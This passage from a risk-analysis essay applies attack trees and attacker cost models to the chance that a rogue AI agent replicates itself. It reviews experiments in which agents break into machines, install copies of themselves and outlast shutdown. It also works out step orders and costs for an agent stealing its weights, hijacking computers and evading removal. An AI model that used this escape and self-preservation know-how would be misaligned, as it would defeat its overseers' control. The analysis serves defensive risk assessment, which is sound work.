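The mistakes come from conditioning probabilities incorrectly or from treating an optional stage as required. The example of the agent that may be strong or weak shows how much conditioning can matter. The agent has a 0.5 chance of passing the first step. If it passes, it is probably strong, so its chance of passing the second step is 0.82. After further successes, its chances at the third and fourth steps are 0.89 and 0.90. Multiplying these four numbers gives the correct chance of passing every step, 0.33. An analyst who used 0.5 for all four steps would get 0.06.

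This is hard even for someone who knows to do it, because the later stages call for probabilities that look overconfident before the earlier ones have succeeded. *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* gives the extreme case of a claim with a true probability of 0.9 that someone divides into two dozen parts. If each part is given 0.95, the product is only 0.29. To get back to 0.9, the average would have to be about 0.996, and few people would give an estimate that high. Carlsmith, replying to Soares, suggested making the underlying factor a premise of its own. For replication, that would mean first estimating how capable the agent is and then estimating each step for an agent of that capability.

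*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) defends multiplying by stages more generally. Yudkowsky had used Kaufman's estimate of the chance that people frozen after death could be revived as a bad example of the method. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities throughout and saw no serious alternative routes. He added that people routinely estimate a conversion rate, such as the share of a website's visitors who buy something, by estimating each step, and that this works much better than guessing the overall rate. He gives no figures, but the comparison seems fair. A website can measure what share of the people who reach each page go on to the next, which is a conditional probability. Only some of the steps in replication have such measurements.

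There is also evidence of the opposite bias. In a 1974 passage reproduced by fs.blog, Daniel Kahneman reports that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will, because they start from the chance of a single step and adjust too little. The two biases are compatible, since this one affects people who judge the whole outcome at once and the other affects people who multiply cautious numbers. Leaving out the steps therefore doesn't protect against error, and Carlsmith notes that a short argument can also hide requirements.

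### Alternatives without limit

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) observed that discussions of advanced AI had mostly followed a single story, in which a research group builds a general AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics correctly replied that such a specific story carries many burdensome details. Sotala addressed this problem with long chains by listing alternatives for each part of the story. An AI might escape by manipulating people or exploiting a technical weakness. Its creators might instead release it for profit, to commit a crime, on ethical grounds, out of desperation or because they trusted it. Or it might remain officially confined but still be in control because nobody dared to go against its advice.

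In his chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala similarly argued that an AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent in every respect, because a high enough level of ability in one field, such as cyberwarfare or social manipulation, might be enough. He wrote that such abilities could appear anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence.

Applied to rogue replication, the argument means adding children to OR nodes. In the invented tree, the agent breaks in to get its own weights, but an insider might hand them over, or a company might deploy the agent with so much access that it doesn't need to break in. An agent released for one purpose could also make copies that nobody agreed to.

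Sotala's list is an AND of ORs rather than one large OR, because each of his example scenarios takes an entry from all five of his categories, which include how the AI became capable and how it got free. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs disjunctive risk models* likewise treats pure AND and pure OR models as simplifications, since a disaster might need A and B together or C alone.

Anyone can also keep adding alternatives to a list. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how slight overestimates add up across a long list. If an agent had ten independent routes with a 0.2 chance of success each, the probability that at least one would succeed is 0.89. If the true chance of each were 0.1, it would be 0.65. According to the essay, people seldom do this calculation openly. They call the case "disjunctive" and leave the reader to imagine a high number. The routes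 are also rarely independent, and a common cause of failure lowers the total further, as it did for the weak agent that failed at all four alternatives.

Soares suggests comparing a chain of requirements for catastrophe with a chain of requirements for survival. In his illustration, humanity has a 50% chance of having enough time, a 75% chance that the technical problem is fairly easy and a 60% chance of a competent research culture, which multiply to 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that survival may not need all three. The same disagreement could arise over a replication tree, and an analyst can test for it by asking one group to estimate the agent's chance of success and another to estimate the defender's. The two probabilities must add up to 1, as they do in the invented tree, where the agent succeeds with probability 0.161 and the defender with 0.839. If the two groups drew their own chains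 and arrived at 5% and 22.5%, the total would be only 27.5%, so at least one group must have treated optional steps as required or set its probabilities too low.

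## Using experiments to put numbers on the steps

The values on the invented tree are guesses, but researchers have measured how often AI agents complete some of the real steps. These results are hard to convert into leaf values. A leaf's value should describe an agent acting on its own in the real world, but each test covers one model, running in one piece of agent software, against a target that researchers built and usually told it to attack.

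### Breaking in

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the longest sequence of consecutive steps in the tree. In more than 1,000 runs, an agent tried to take control of a second machine and install a working copy there. The targets were weakly defended and stored login details where an intruder could find them.

The share of runs that produced a working copy rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 16% for Opus 4.5 in November and 81% for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last two figures mostly measure installation rather than hacking skill, since Opus 4.5 had already gained full control of the target in all 37 runs in which it did not refuse. Most of its runs failed at the last step, when it had started the software that runs the model but the copy did not respond. In an attack tree, the value for intrusion against these targets should therefore be close to 1 for both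 Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

These rates exclude refusals, which were common for some models. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, and counting those as failures would lower its success rate from 19% to 7%. Excluding refusals suits an attack tree, which models an attacker trying to reach the root, but would not suit a forecast of how often replication will happen. The samples are also small, and nine successes in the remaining 47 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 33%.

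In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an AI worm around an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single processor. They released it into an isolated network of 33 simulated servers, workstations and internet-connected devices. The worm did not know in advance what was on the network or what vulnerabilities the machines had. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening. In an average run, the worm gained administrator control of 23 machines and started copies of itself on 20.

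That one experiment offers several possible values for the intrusion leaf:

- Counting every attempt equally, the worm gained control 44% of the time.
- Averaging machine by machine gives 52% for published software flaws and 55% for more general weaknesses, such as poor configuration. These figures are higher because a hard machine collects many failed attempts, while an easy one drops out after its first success.
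- After a week of attempts, the worm controlled about 70% of the machines.
- For an agent that needs only one machine out of the 33, the chance would be close to 1.

The analyst's wording of the leaf determines which of these figures to use. "Gets into a given machine at the first try" and "gets into some machine within a week" are different steps, even if both appear on the tree as "intrusion".

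All the values would be lower on a real network, because every machine in the test had at least one weakness and none had software to detect or stop an attack. Guan and colleagues say that their results show how well the agent identifies and exploits weaknesses, not whether it could find a few vulnerable machines among many secure ones.

The worm also made measurement harder because it sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt. Guan and colleagues therefore did not trust the worm's records of what it had done, and checked each machine separately for signs of control and a running copy.

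### Installing a copy that works

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, a team at Fudan University tested installation without requiring agents to break into a machine. The researchers told each agent to replicate, gave it a passkey to request a second machine, and stored its weights where it could reach them. They left some necessary software off the installation list so that the agent had to notice what was missing. A trial counted as a success if the copy was running on the new machine and answered a greeting.

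Of 32 agents, each built on a different open-weight model, 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two each succeeded in seven trials, so their true success rates could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. The newest of these models came out in January 2025, so the exact rates matter less now than what influenced them. Models with higher scores on general tests tended to replicate more often, and the researchers think the agent software mattered too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own, stronger models could complete only a few of the main steps, but the Fudan team suggests that those tests understated what the models could do.

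Guan and colleagues also found that the software around the model made a large difference. Their agent kept making errors when it tried to install itself unaided, so they gave it ready-made installation tools. With these, it installed a copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over. That figure covers the agent software but not the model, because the copies in the main experiment all used models running on a shared set of processors to save hardware. In a separate test on machines with their own processors, the agent installed both the software and the model in 22 of 32 attempts, or 69%.

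Some failures have little to do with the model's ability. In the Palisade runs that failed after one agent handed the installation to a second, the usual cause was a file transfer that timed out or a model that reached its text limit. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that errors in using tools account for half or more of the failed tasks in many agent tests. A developer can fix such problems without improving the model, so a leaf value taken from one of these tests could rise quickly.

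The invented tree has no leaf for installation. An analyst could add one beneath the root, where every path would need it, and use the 69% as a starting estimate for an agent with good tools.

### Surviving and paying

There is less evidence on the other leaves. The closest test of staying in operation is the experiment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in which an automated process keeps shutting down parts of a service. The researchers asked each agent to keep the service available and did not mention copying. Starting more instances in the same place helped only briefly, because the process removed those too. To escape it, the agent had to set up a separate deployment of itself elsewhere on the same group of machines.

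Most of the agents copied themselves but did not escape. The researchers tested 21 configurations, counting some models twice with different reasoning settings. Fourteen configurations never moved to a separate deployment, and the highest rate was 70% of runs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Six configurations started at least one new instance in every run, but the best of those six moved to a separate deployment in only 40% of runs. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), which uses the same scenario, describes a failed run in which the agent did not recognise that its efforts were futile and never tried a new deployment.

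The agents already had permission to use the machines, and the threat was a fixed program, not a person looking for them. The models are also old, the newest dating from May 2025. Because nobody told the agents to escape, a low score might mean an agent did not think of moving, or had no reason to, even if it could have. The worm survived for seven days, but on a network where nobody was trying to remove it. None of these experiments measured how often a copy lasts thirty days while people look for it.

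The main source for the steps of getting money and renting servers is *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2025. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting weights out, installing a copy and persisting. Models could rent servers from cloud companies and copy weights out where security was simple, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. AISI's later results were better, but according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute still judged in December 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers.

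The 2026 experiments have since weakened the first half of that judgement for poorly defended machines. They did not test earning money or renting servers, so the evidence is oldest for the only path through the invented tree that avoids intrusion.

### What the tests give away

Set beside the invented values, the results look like this:

| Leaf | Invented value | Nearest test result | Not tested |
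|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 0.3 | 97% of runs for Claude Opus 4.6 (Air and colleagues); 44% of attempts for the worm (Guan and colleagues) | Finding a suitable machine; getting past defenses |
| Copying the weights out | 0.5 | Possible where security is simple (*RepliBench*) | A leading developer's security |
| A good enough open-weight model | 0.4 | Kept a worm spreading for a week (Guan and colleagues) | Earning money; surviving a search |
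| Earnings | 0.5 | Some success at persuasion in simulations (AISI) | Covering a month's costs |
| Rented servers | 0.8 | Able to rent, but poor at identity checks (*RepliBench*) | Models newer than April 2025 |
| Staying in operation | 0.5 | 0% to 70% of runs (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*) | Thirty days; people searching |

The 97% is too high for the intrusion leaf, because the leaf also covers finding a vulnerable machine with the right hardware, which the researchers supplied. Using it there would raise the probability at the root from 0.161 to 0.34. If an agent had a 0.3 chance of finding such a machine, the leaf's value would be 0.3 × 0.97 = 0.29, almost the same as before. A result from weak test servers also doesn't show how likely an agent is to break into a developer's systems, so an analyst using real data would have to split the shared leaf in two.

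Outside experts had similar doubts about the Palisade result. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* notes that the researchers instructed the models to replicate and pointed them at deliberately vulnerable systems. One expert, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, called the agent "more a worm with a planner attached". The experts' main practical objection was the models' size, since moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. Another expert, Jeff Watkins, said a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate because it needs too much hardware.

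The objection about planted weaknesses is fair, although agents did break into at least one real company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. The objection about size is weaker, since an agent does not have to put a model on every machine. Only five of the 33 machines in the worm experiment had suitable processors. The copies on the other machines were much smaller and sent their queries to a model running elsewhere. An agent could also switch to a smaller model than Mythos. Neither experiment included a defender who was watching, so it is still unknown whether anybody would notice.

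More realistic tests carry risks. AISI gave agents internet access during a cybersecurity test to match a real attacker's tools, and in a few runs the agents took action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests and tightened internet access before resuming most of its work in October. Researchers can therefore hardly test how well an agent finds vulnerable machines on the open internet.

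### Multiplying along one route

When an agent nearly always fails, researchers learn very little from running the whole task. Suppose a task has three steps and the agent has a 10% chance of completing each. It would complete the whole task once in 1,000 runs on average, so 100 runs would usually produce no successes.

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), which included tests of self-proliferation. They divided a task into milestones that the agent must pass in a fixed order. For each milestone, they started the agent as if it had already passed the earlier ones and measured how often it passed that one. Multiplying these success rates gives an estimate for the whole task. In the three-step example, 100 runs from each starting point would produce about ten successes per step, enough for a rough estimate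 of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked the method on ten tasks that agents could complete often enough for a direct comparison. They ran each full task 100 times and each milestone 100 times separately. When they counted a full run as successful only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer in the planned order, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for only one task. When they counted any run with the right final answer, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated success.

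The estimates were too low because the agents had other ways to reach the answer. A list of milestones is one AND node with no OR nodes beneath it, so multiplying the milestones' probabilities gives the probability of a single path. In the invented tree, an analyst who followed only the path with an open-weight model and paid servers would get 0.08, but the probability of reaching the root by any path is 0.161. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with a strong natural order, which should have favoured the method. They expect the error to grow as tasks become more complex and offer more routes.

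Agents could control one Palisade server without logging in, and 94% of runs gained full control of it. Treating the login as a required milestone would have limited the estimate to 79%, an error of at least 15 percentage points from a single step.

The models in both of these 2024 papers are long out of date, but the method is still in use, and later work has examined what conclusions its results can support. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) returned to a task from the DeepMind tests. Two Gemini 1.0 models had failed all ten runs at each of the task's four milestones, and Phuong and colleagues had estimated the chance of completing the task in one trial at less than 1 in 2,700. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, counting each try at a milestone as one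 attempt.

The record of forty failures supports up to 185 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed.

The difference comes from how many successes the agent needs in a row. Suppose the true success rate at each milestone were 8.8%, low enough that forty straight failures would still happen 2.5% of the time. An agent that starts again after each failure needs four successes in a row, and has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of getting them on any one pass. An agent that keeps its progress needs four successes in total, and has about a 0.8% chance of getting them within ten attempts.

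A rogue agent would probably fall somewhere between these cases. It would keep the weights it had already copied if a server company turned it away, but it could lose everything it had on a machine it had broken into if somebody discovered the intrusion.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that their guarantee does not hold if the agent can skip a milestone or take another route. The guarantee also requires that an agent do no better in practice than it did from the prepared starting points, and the tests do not check this. An agent that reaches a step by itself may be in a better or worse position than the one the researchers arranged.

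Running the whole task has the opposite weakness, because it can make an agent look bad at a step it never reached. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents on long security tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed poor at reusing things from earlier in a task, but in most of its failed runs it had not got far enough to have anything to reuse.

Using both kinds of test with an attack tree would avoid some of these problems. An analyst could measure the leaves separately, combine their values through the tree, including its OR nodes, and then compare the result with the success rate in complete runs. If agents reach the root more often than the tree predicts, some leaf values are too low, the steps share a common cause, or the agents are using a route that the analyst did not draw.

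### One success in ten attempts

Published scores often differ from the chance of success in a single attempt. *RepliBench* reports "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. On this measure, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of 20 when AISI counted only the hardest versions.

If the attempts are independent and every task in a group is equally hard, a pass@10 score of 50% corresponds to a success rate of 6.7% per attempt, since 1 − 0.933¹⁰ = 0.5. But if the model always completes half the tasks and never completes the other half, its success rate per attempt is 50%. The score alone isn't enough to tell which of these cases applies, or whether the truth is somewhere in between.

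The gap widens when an analyst multiplies the probabilities of several steps. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of four required steps within ten attempts, its chance of passing all four is about 6%. With only one attempt per step, its chance of passing each is 6.7%, and its chance of passing all four is about 1 in 50,000.

Which figure is more realistic depends on the leaf. An agent can usually retry a failed installation on a machine it controls, so the higher figure may be fair there. A failed identity check or a clumsy intrusion could alert somebody and make the next attempt harder, so the rate per attempt is safer for those leaves. Using a pass@10 score for a leaf and then assuming that the agent can repeat the step would count retries twice.

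### Asking experts about the untested steps

Where no suitable test exists, an analyst has to rely on judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) tries to connect that judgement to test results. In its standard question, an estimator imagines a model for which a given benchmark task is the hardest it can solve consistently. The estimator then gives the success rate that a particular kind of attacker, with access to that model, would have at one step of an attack on a particular target. The estimator also gives the lowest and highest plausible values, and checks whether the improvement over the attacker's success rate without the model seems reasonable.

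The method was applied to people who use AI to carry out attacks, but the same kind of question would work for a rogue agent. An analyst might ask experts, "If the hardest thing a model can do consistently is replicate onto an undefended test server, how likely is it to keep a copy running for thirty days?" Repeating the question for several benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty would produce an estimate for each. When a new model solves a harder task, the analyst can use the estimate for that task without consulting the experts again.

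The result is still an estimate, because nobody has data connecting benchmark scores to a month of survival. The experts have to judge that connection themselves, and it may be the most uncertain part of the calculation. The range between their lowest and highest values at least records some of that uncertainty, and the analyst can use the range when calculating values for nodes higher in the tree.

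### How quickly the values go out of date

METR tracks progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the time horizon on its largely software-based tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It had estimated the doubling time at about seven months in 2025 and about four months in January 2026.

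AISI has revised its figures for cybersecurity tasks in the same direction. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and that two newer models then did significantly better than the February trend predicted.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly a tenfold increase in a year. Suppose a step would take a skilled person eight hours and the best models have a time horizon of two hours. The models will usually fail at the step, but two doublings, or about seven months, would bring them to a 50% success rate. The trend applies better to the leaf for setting up a model, which resembles METR's tasks, than to the leaf for staying in operation for thirty days. Staying in operation is mostly waiting, and its difficulty depends on what other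 people do in that time.

Progress on a single step can also be much less steady than the general trend. In the Palisade tests, the Claude models gained ten percentage points in the six months from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, then 65 points in the next three months, to Opus 4.6. Extending a straight line through the first two results gives about 21% for Opus 4.6, but it scored 81%.

The models in the open-weight leaf lag behind the leading closed models. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Testing a leading closed model therefore gives a rough forecast of what anyone will be able to download about half a year later.

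## Agents that reorder, retry and switch routes

The costs and probabilities so far assume that the agent chooses all its steps at the start and pays for every one before finding out which ones worked. For example, the $14,000 cost of downloading a model and paying for servers includes $3,000 for staying in operation. At the invented probabilities, an agent on this path fails to get a copy running 84% of the time, and in those cases it would not need to spend the $3,000.

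A real agent sees how one step turns out before it spends resources on the next. It can stop early, change its plans or try again, and each of these means that replication takes fewer resources or is more likely than in the standard calculation.

### Paying for everything in advance

Much of this work comes from a group of Estonian researchers who wanted to know whether an attack would be profitable. *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, by Buldas, Laud and colleagues, assumes that attackers act only if they expect to gain. In one of its examples, an attack costs $14,000 and has a 10% chance of bringing in $150,000, for an average profit of $1,000 before penalties. Subtracting the expected penalties for being caught leaves an average loss of $100.

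Their attacker picks exactly one child of every OR node. Jürgenson and Willemson, in *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, dropped that restriction, because an attacker may do better by trying several alternatives. In their "parallel model", the attacker chooses a set of leaves, attempts all of them, and can expect

Outcome = p · Gains − (sum of the leaves' expenses)

Here p is the chance that the successful steps are enough to reach the root, and Gains is what reaching the root is worth. A leaf's expenses are its cost plus the expected penalty for attempting it. The attacker calculates the expected profit for every set of leaves that could reach the root and picks the set with the highest, or does nothing if no set is profitable.

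In their example, the attacker needs C and either A or B. Each step costs 1,100 and succeeds 80% of the time, and overall success is worth 10,000. Attempting only A and C yields an average profit of 4,200. Adding B costs another 1,100 but raises the chance of success from 64% to 76.8%, so the average profit rises to 4,380.

The effect can be larger in the invented replication tree. Suppose thirty days of operation are worth $160,000 to the agent and it faces no penalties. Each of the three paths alone then loses money on average. For example, stealing the weights and hijacking computers costs $13,000 and has a 0.075 chance of success, so its average return is only $12,000. Attempting all six leaves costs $24,000 but has a 0.161 chance of success, so the agent makes about $1,800 on average. A defender who checked the paths one at a time would wrongly conclude that the agent had no reason to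 try.

Jürgenson and Willemson acknowledge that the attacker in their model keeps going even after failing at a step the attack requires. In the replication tree, this means the agent would still pay to rent servers after failing to earn the money for them.

### Stopping when a step fails

They addressed this in a second paper, *Serial Model for Attack Tree Computations*, in which the attacker puts the chosen steps in order and attempts them one at a time. The attacker skips any step whose result can no longer affect whether the attack reaches the root. The attack ends once the root has been reached or can no longer be reached.

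For the path that downloads a model and pays for servers, the average cost becomes:

- $4,000 to set up the open-weight model, which the agent always pays
- $5,000 for earnings, but only if the model is good enough (probability 0.4), for an average of $2,000
- $2,000 for servers, but only if the agent has also earned the money (0.2), for an average of $400
- $3,000 for staying in operation, but only if the agent has also rented the servers (0.16), for an average of $480

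The total is $6,880, about half of the $14,000 the agent would pay in advance, and the chance of success is still 0.08. Downloading a model and hijacking computers costs $7,560 on average, and stealing the weights and hijacking computers costs $9,050. This last path was the cheapest when paid for in advance but is now the most expensive, because it begins with an $8,000 step that usually fails.

The order of the steps affects these averages. If an attacker needs every step and can attempt them in any order, the best plan is to start with the step with the lowest ratio of cost to chance of failure. Cheap steps that are likely to fail therefore come first. On the path that downloads a model and pays for servers, staying in operation has the lowest ratio, but an agent cannot begin with that. The open-weight model has the next lowest ratio. If the agent earned money and rented servers before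 testing the model, the average cost would rise from $6,880 to $8,080.

Even a badly chosen order is no worse for the attacker than paying in advance. Jürgenson and Willemson proved that, for the same set of steps in any order, the serial attacker's outcome is at least as good as the parallel attacker's. The proof has two parts:

- The chance of reaching the root is the same in both models, because the serial attacker leaves out only steps that can no longer make a difference.
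- The serial attacker pays for each step only if the attack gets that far. The probability of that is at most 1, so the average expenses cannot be higher than in the parallel model.

If there are at least two steps and all of them cost something, the serial attacker does strictly better, because the last step is sometimes pointless by the time the attacker reaches it, and skipping it saves its cost. The only exception would be a last step that always decides the outcome by itself, but then the earlier steps are pointless and the attacker skips those instead.

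An agent can therefore do better than the standard calculation predicts without a clever plan, as long as it notices that a step has failed and that some of the remaining steps no longer matter. Noticing this is close to the fourth ability on the 2023 list from Kinniment and colleagues.

The saving is also large for an agent that is willing to use every route. Suppose the agent first tests the open-weight model. If the model is good enough, the agent tries to earn money and rent servers, and breaks into somebody's computers only if that fails. If the model is not good enough, the agent has to steal its own weights, and earning money is pointless because the intrusion leaf also covers computers. This plan has the same 0.161 chance of success as attempting all six leaves at once, but costs $14,400 on average instead of $24,000. A single path paid for in advance costs roughly as much as this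 plan and has half the chance of success.

Finding the best order can be difficult. Six leaves have 720 possible orders, although many make no sense, and the attacker also has to decide which leaves to include. Kordy and colleagues note that the search may take more than exponential time. *Optimal Adversary Behavior for the Serial Model of Financial Attack Trees* (2010) presents a method whose running time is proportional to the size of the tree, but it works only under certain assumptions.

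### Choosing each step along the way

A serial attacker still fixes the order of its steps in advance. Jürgenson and Willemson would have preferred to let the attacker choose each step after seeing the earlier results, but considered this too complicated to analyse with their methods.

Buldas and Stepanenko later did so in their "fully adaptive model". Lenin (2015), in *Reliable and Efficient Determination of the Likelihood of Rational Attacks*, describes it as a game with a single player. At each turn, the attacker picks a step and pays its cost C. The step succeeds with probability p and fails without consequences with probability q. Otherwise, somebody catches the attacker, who pays a penalty Π and has to stop. The value of a position A to the attacker is the largest of 0 and, for each available step,

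−C − (1 − p − q) · Π + p · U(A after success) + q · U(A after failure)

U is the value of a position. It equals Gains once the attacker has reached the root, and 0 once the root is out of reach. The 0 among the options represents giving up.

The calculation works backwards from the end. Suppose that thirty days of operation are worth $100,000 to the agent and that nobody ever catches it, so that q is simply 1 − p. The main positions in the invented tree then have these values:

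| What the agent has | Best next step | Value (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| A model and computers | Stay in operation | −3 + 0.5 × 100 = 47 |
| An open-weight model, after failing to pay for computers | Intrusion | −8 + 0.3 × 47 = 6.1 |
| An open-weight model and money | Rent servers | −2 + 0.8 × 47 + 0.2 × 6.1 = 36.8 |
| An open-weight model only | Earn money | −5 + 0.5 × 36.8 + 0.5 × 6.1 = 16.5 |
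| Nothing, after finding the open-weight model inadequate | Give up | 0 |
| Nothing yet | Test the open-weight model | −4 + 0.4 × 16.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 2.6 |

The agent gives up in the fifth row because stealing its own weights would lose $1,550 on average. But in the second row, where it already has a model, the same intrusion is worth attempting. Whether the agent tries to break in therefore depends on what has already happened, so an analyst can't describe it with one fixed probability on the intrusion leaf.

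In a tree this small, a serial attacker could do just as well by leaving out the leaf for copying the weights and choosing the right order for the rest. The two models differ when the best order depends on earlier results, which is more likely in a larger tree.

### Overestimating the attacker on purpose

The exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Each leaf can be untried, successful or failed, so six leaves have up to 3⁶ = 729 combinations and thirty leaves have about 200 trillion. Buldas and Stepanenko therefore calculated an upper limit on what the attacker could gain, using two rules:

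- U(A and B) is at most the smaller of U(A) and U(B).
- U(A or B) is at most U(A) + U(B).

The first rule holds because having to do both A and B can't be better for the attacker than having to do only one of them for the same reward. The second holds because a choice between A and B can't be worth more to the attacker than the chance to try each separately for the full reward. The second rule also requires that A and B share no steps. If they do share a step, the analyst can divide its cost and penalty by the number of times it appears, which makes the attack look easier than it is.

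An upper limit is useful because it can only err by being too high. If an attack would be unprofitable even at the limit, it is unprofitable in reality, provided that the tree and its values are right. An estimate that might be too high or too low gives no such assurance. Lenin makes this criticism of methods that report the best attack they find, since the attacker might find a better one.

However, the limit can be very loose. With the same $100,000 reward, the two rules give the invented tree a limit of $47,000, while the exact value is $2,600. The agent would lose money unless thirty days of operation were worth at least about $78,000 to it, but the rules can prove a loss only for rewards up to $10,000. A defender who relied on the rules would spend money to prevent many attacks that no profit-seeking agent would attempt.

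Lenin accepts some of this "over-securing" so that a computer can finish the calculation. He also points out that the earlier models became harder to calculate as they became more realistic, up to the fully adaptive model, and then easier again when researchers gave attackers powers that no real attacker has.

### Trying again

One of those powers is unlimited retries. If each attempt at a step costs C and succeeds with probability p, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed, after 1/p attempts and at a cost of C/p on average. Intrusion, at $8,000 an attempt with a 0.3 chance of success, would cost about $26,700 on average.

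The three paths now have three different prices, in thousands of dollars:

| Path | Paid in advance | Stopping at the first failure | Retrying until every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the weights and hijack computers | 13 | 9.1 | 36.7 |
| Download a model and pay for servers | 14 | 6.9 | 28.5 |
| Download a model and hijack computers | 15 | 7.6 | 42.7 |

The costs in the last column are higher because they are for certain success, while those in the other two are for a chance of 8% or less. Stealing the weights is cheapest for an agent that pays in advance, but downloading a model and paying for servers is cheapest for one that can retry. This is mostly because the cost of intrusion more than triples when the agent can retry.

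The last column is wrong about the open-weight model, though. It gives the expected cost as $4,000 ÷ 0.4 = $10,000, which assumes that each attempt has an independent 40% chance of success. But the 0.4 expresses uncertainty about whether a good enough model exists, and if none does, the agent will fail however many times it retries.

A sensible agent would test the best available model once, for $4,000:

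- With probability 0.4, the model is good enough. Earning money, renting servers and staying in operation then cost another $18,500, with retries.
- With probability 0.6, it is not good enough. The agent then has to steal its own weights and hijack computers, which costs another $36,700.

The average cost is $33,400, higher than the mistaken figure of $28,500. The test is still worthwhile, since an agent that skipped it and went straight to stealing the weights would pay $36,700.

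Retrying can also cost more than C/p when a failure sets the agent back. If somebody shuts down a copy in its third week, the agent may also lose its rented servers and have to find new ones. In the invented tree, this would add an average of $2,500 to the cost of any plan with rented servers. The formula is most reliable for steps such as installation, where an agent that fails can often start again from the same place.

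### Budgets, deadlines and getting caught

A real agent can't retry indefinitely. Suppose it has $24,000 and thirty days for intrusion, and each attempt takes ten days, as in the earlier example. It can make three attempts, which give it a 66% chance of getting in. For a 95% chance, it would need nine attempts, which would cost $72,000 and take three months. The average cost of $26,700 is therefore much less than an agent needs to be fairly certain of getting in.

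*Calculating adversarial risk from attack trees* gives each step a function from the attacker's investment to the chance of success, instead of a fixed probability. For intrusion, the function would give 0.3 for $8,000, 0.51 for $16,000 and 0.66 for $24,000. Fixed values imply that spending more on a step never helps, which is hardly plausible for an agent that can buy more computing.

The risk of getting caught also limits retries. Suppose each attempted intrusion costs $8,000 and has a 30% chance of succeeding (p), a 60% chance of failing unnoticed (q), and a 10% chance of getting the agent shut down. According to Lenin, a step with unlimited retries is then equivalent to a single attempt with a success probability of p/(1 − q) and a cost of C/(1 − q), where C is the cost of each actual attempt. In this example, the agent has a 75% chance of success at an average cost of $20,000. It is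 shut down in the other 25% of cases, and spending more money would not remove that risk.

Willemson (2010) distinguishes failures that end the whole attack, as when the police arrest the attacker, from failures that end only one step. For an AI agent, which kind of failure occurs may depend on how many copies are already running. If a failed intrusion leads a developer to shut down the only copy, the attack is over, but an agent with copies elsewhere could continue. Similarly, Lenin dropped the rule that a caught attacker must stop, because real attackers sometimes carry on after being detected.

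Repeated failures can also make a step harder. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) models an attacker whose chance of getting past a security measure stays the same or falls with each failure, and who is locked out after a fixed number of attempts. The attacker can leave one route, try another and come back later. Tan and colleagues show that the attacker's best strategy is to give each available step a score, based on its past failures and what it would open up, and always take the step with the highest score. A computer can calculate these scores without listing every route.

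Their example shows how much it can matter that one step serves several routes. The attacker can take a slow route that always works, or complete a quick step that opens twenty options. Each option takes little time, but the attacker can try it only once, with a 10% chance of success. Rewards shrink with time, so the slow route is worth 0.082. The quick step and its options are worth 0.177, because the attacker has to complete the quick step only once and will probably succeed at one of the options. If an analyst draws twenty separate routes, each with its own copy of the quick step, the slow route wrongly looks better. For a rogue agent, the quick step might be gaining access to a network that contains many machines.

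Their method works only if each step appears in one place, so it would not work directly on the invented tree, where intrusion is a step in two branches that meet at an AND node.

### The same budget with and without a fixed plan

The ability to change plans is more valuable when an attacker's total spending is limited. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga extend their budget calculation to steps that may fail, but they still assume that the attacker chooses all the steps in advance.

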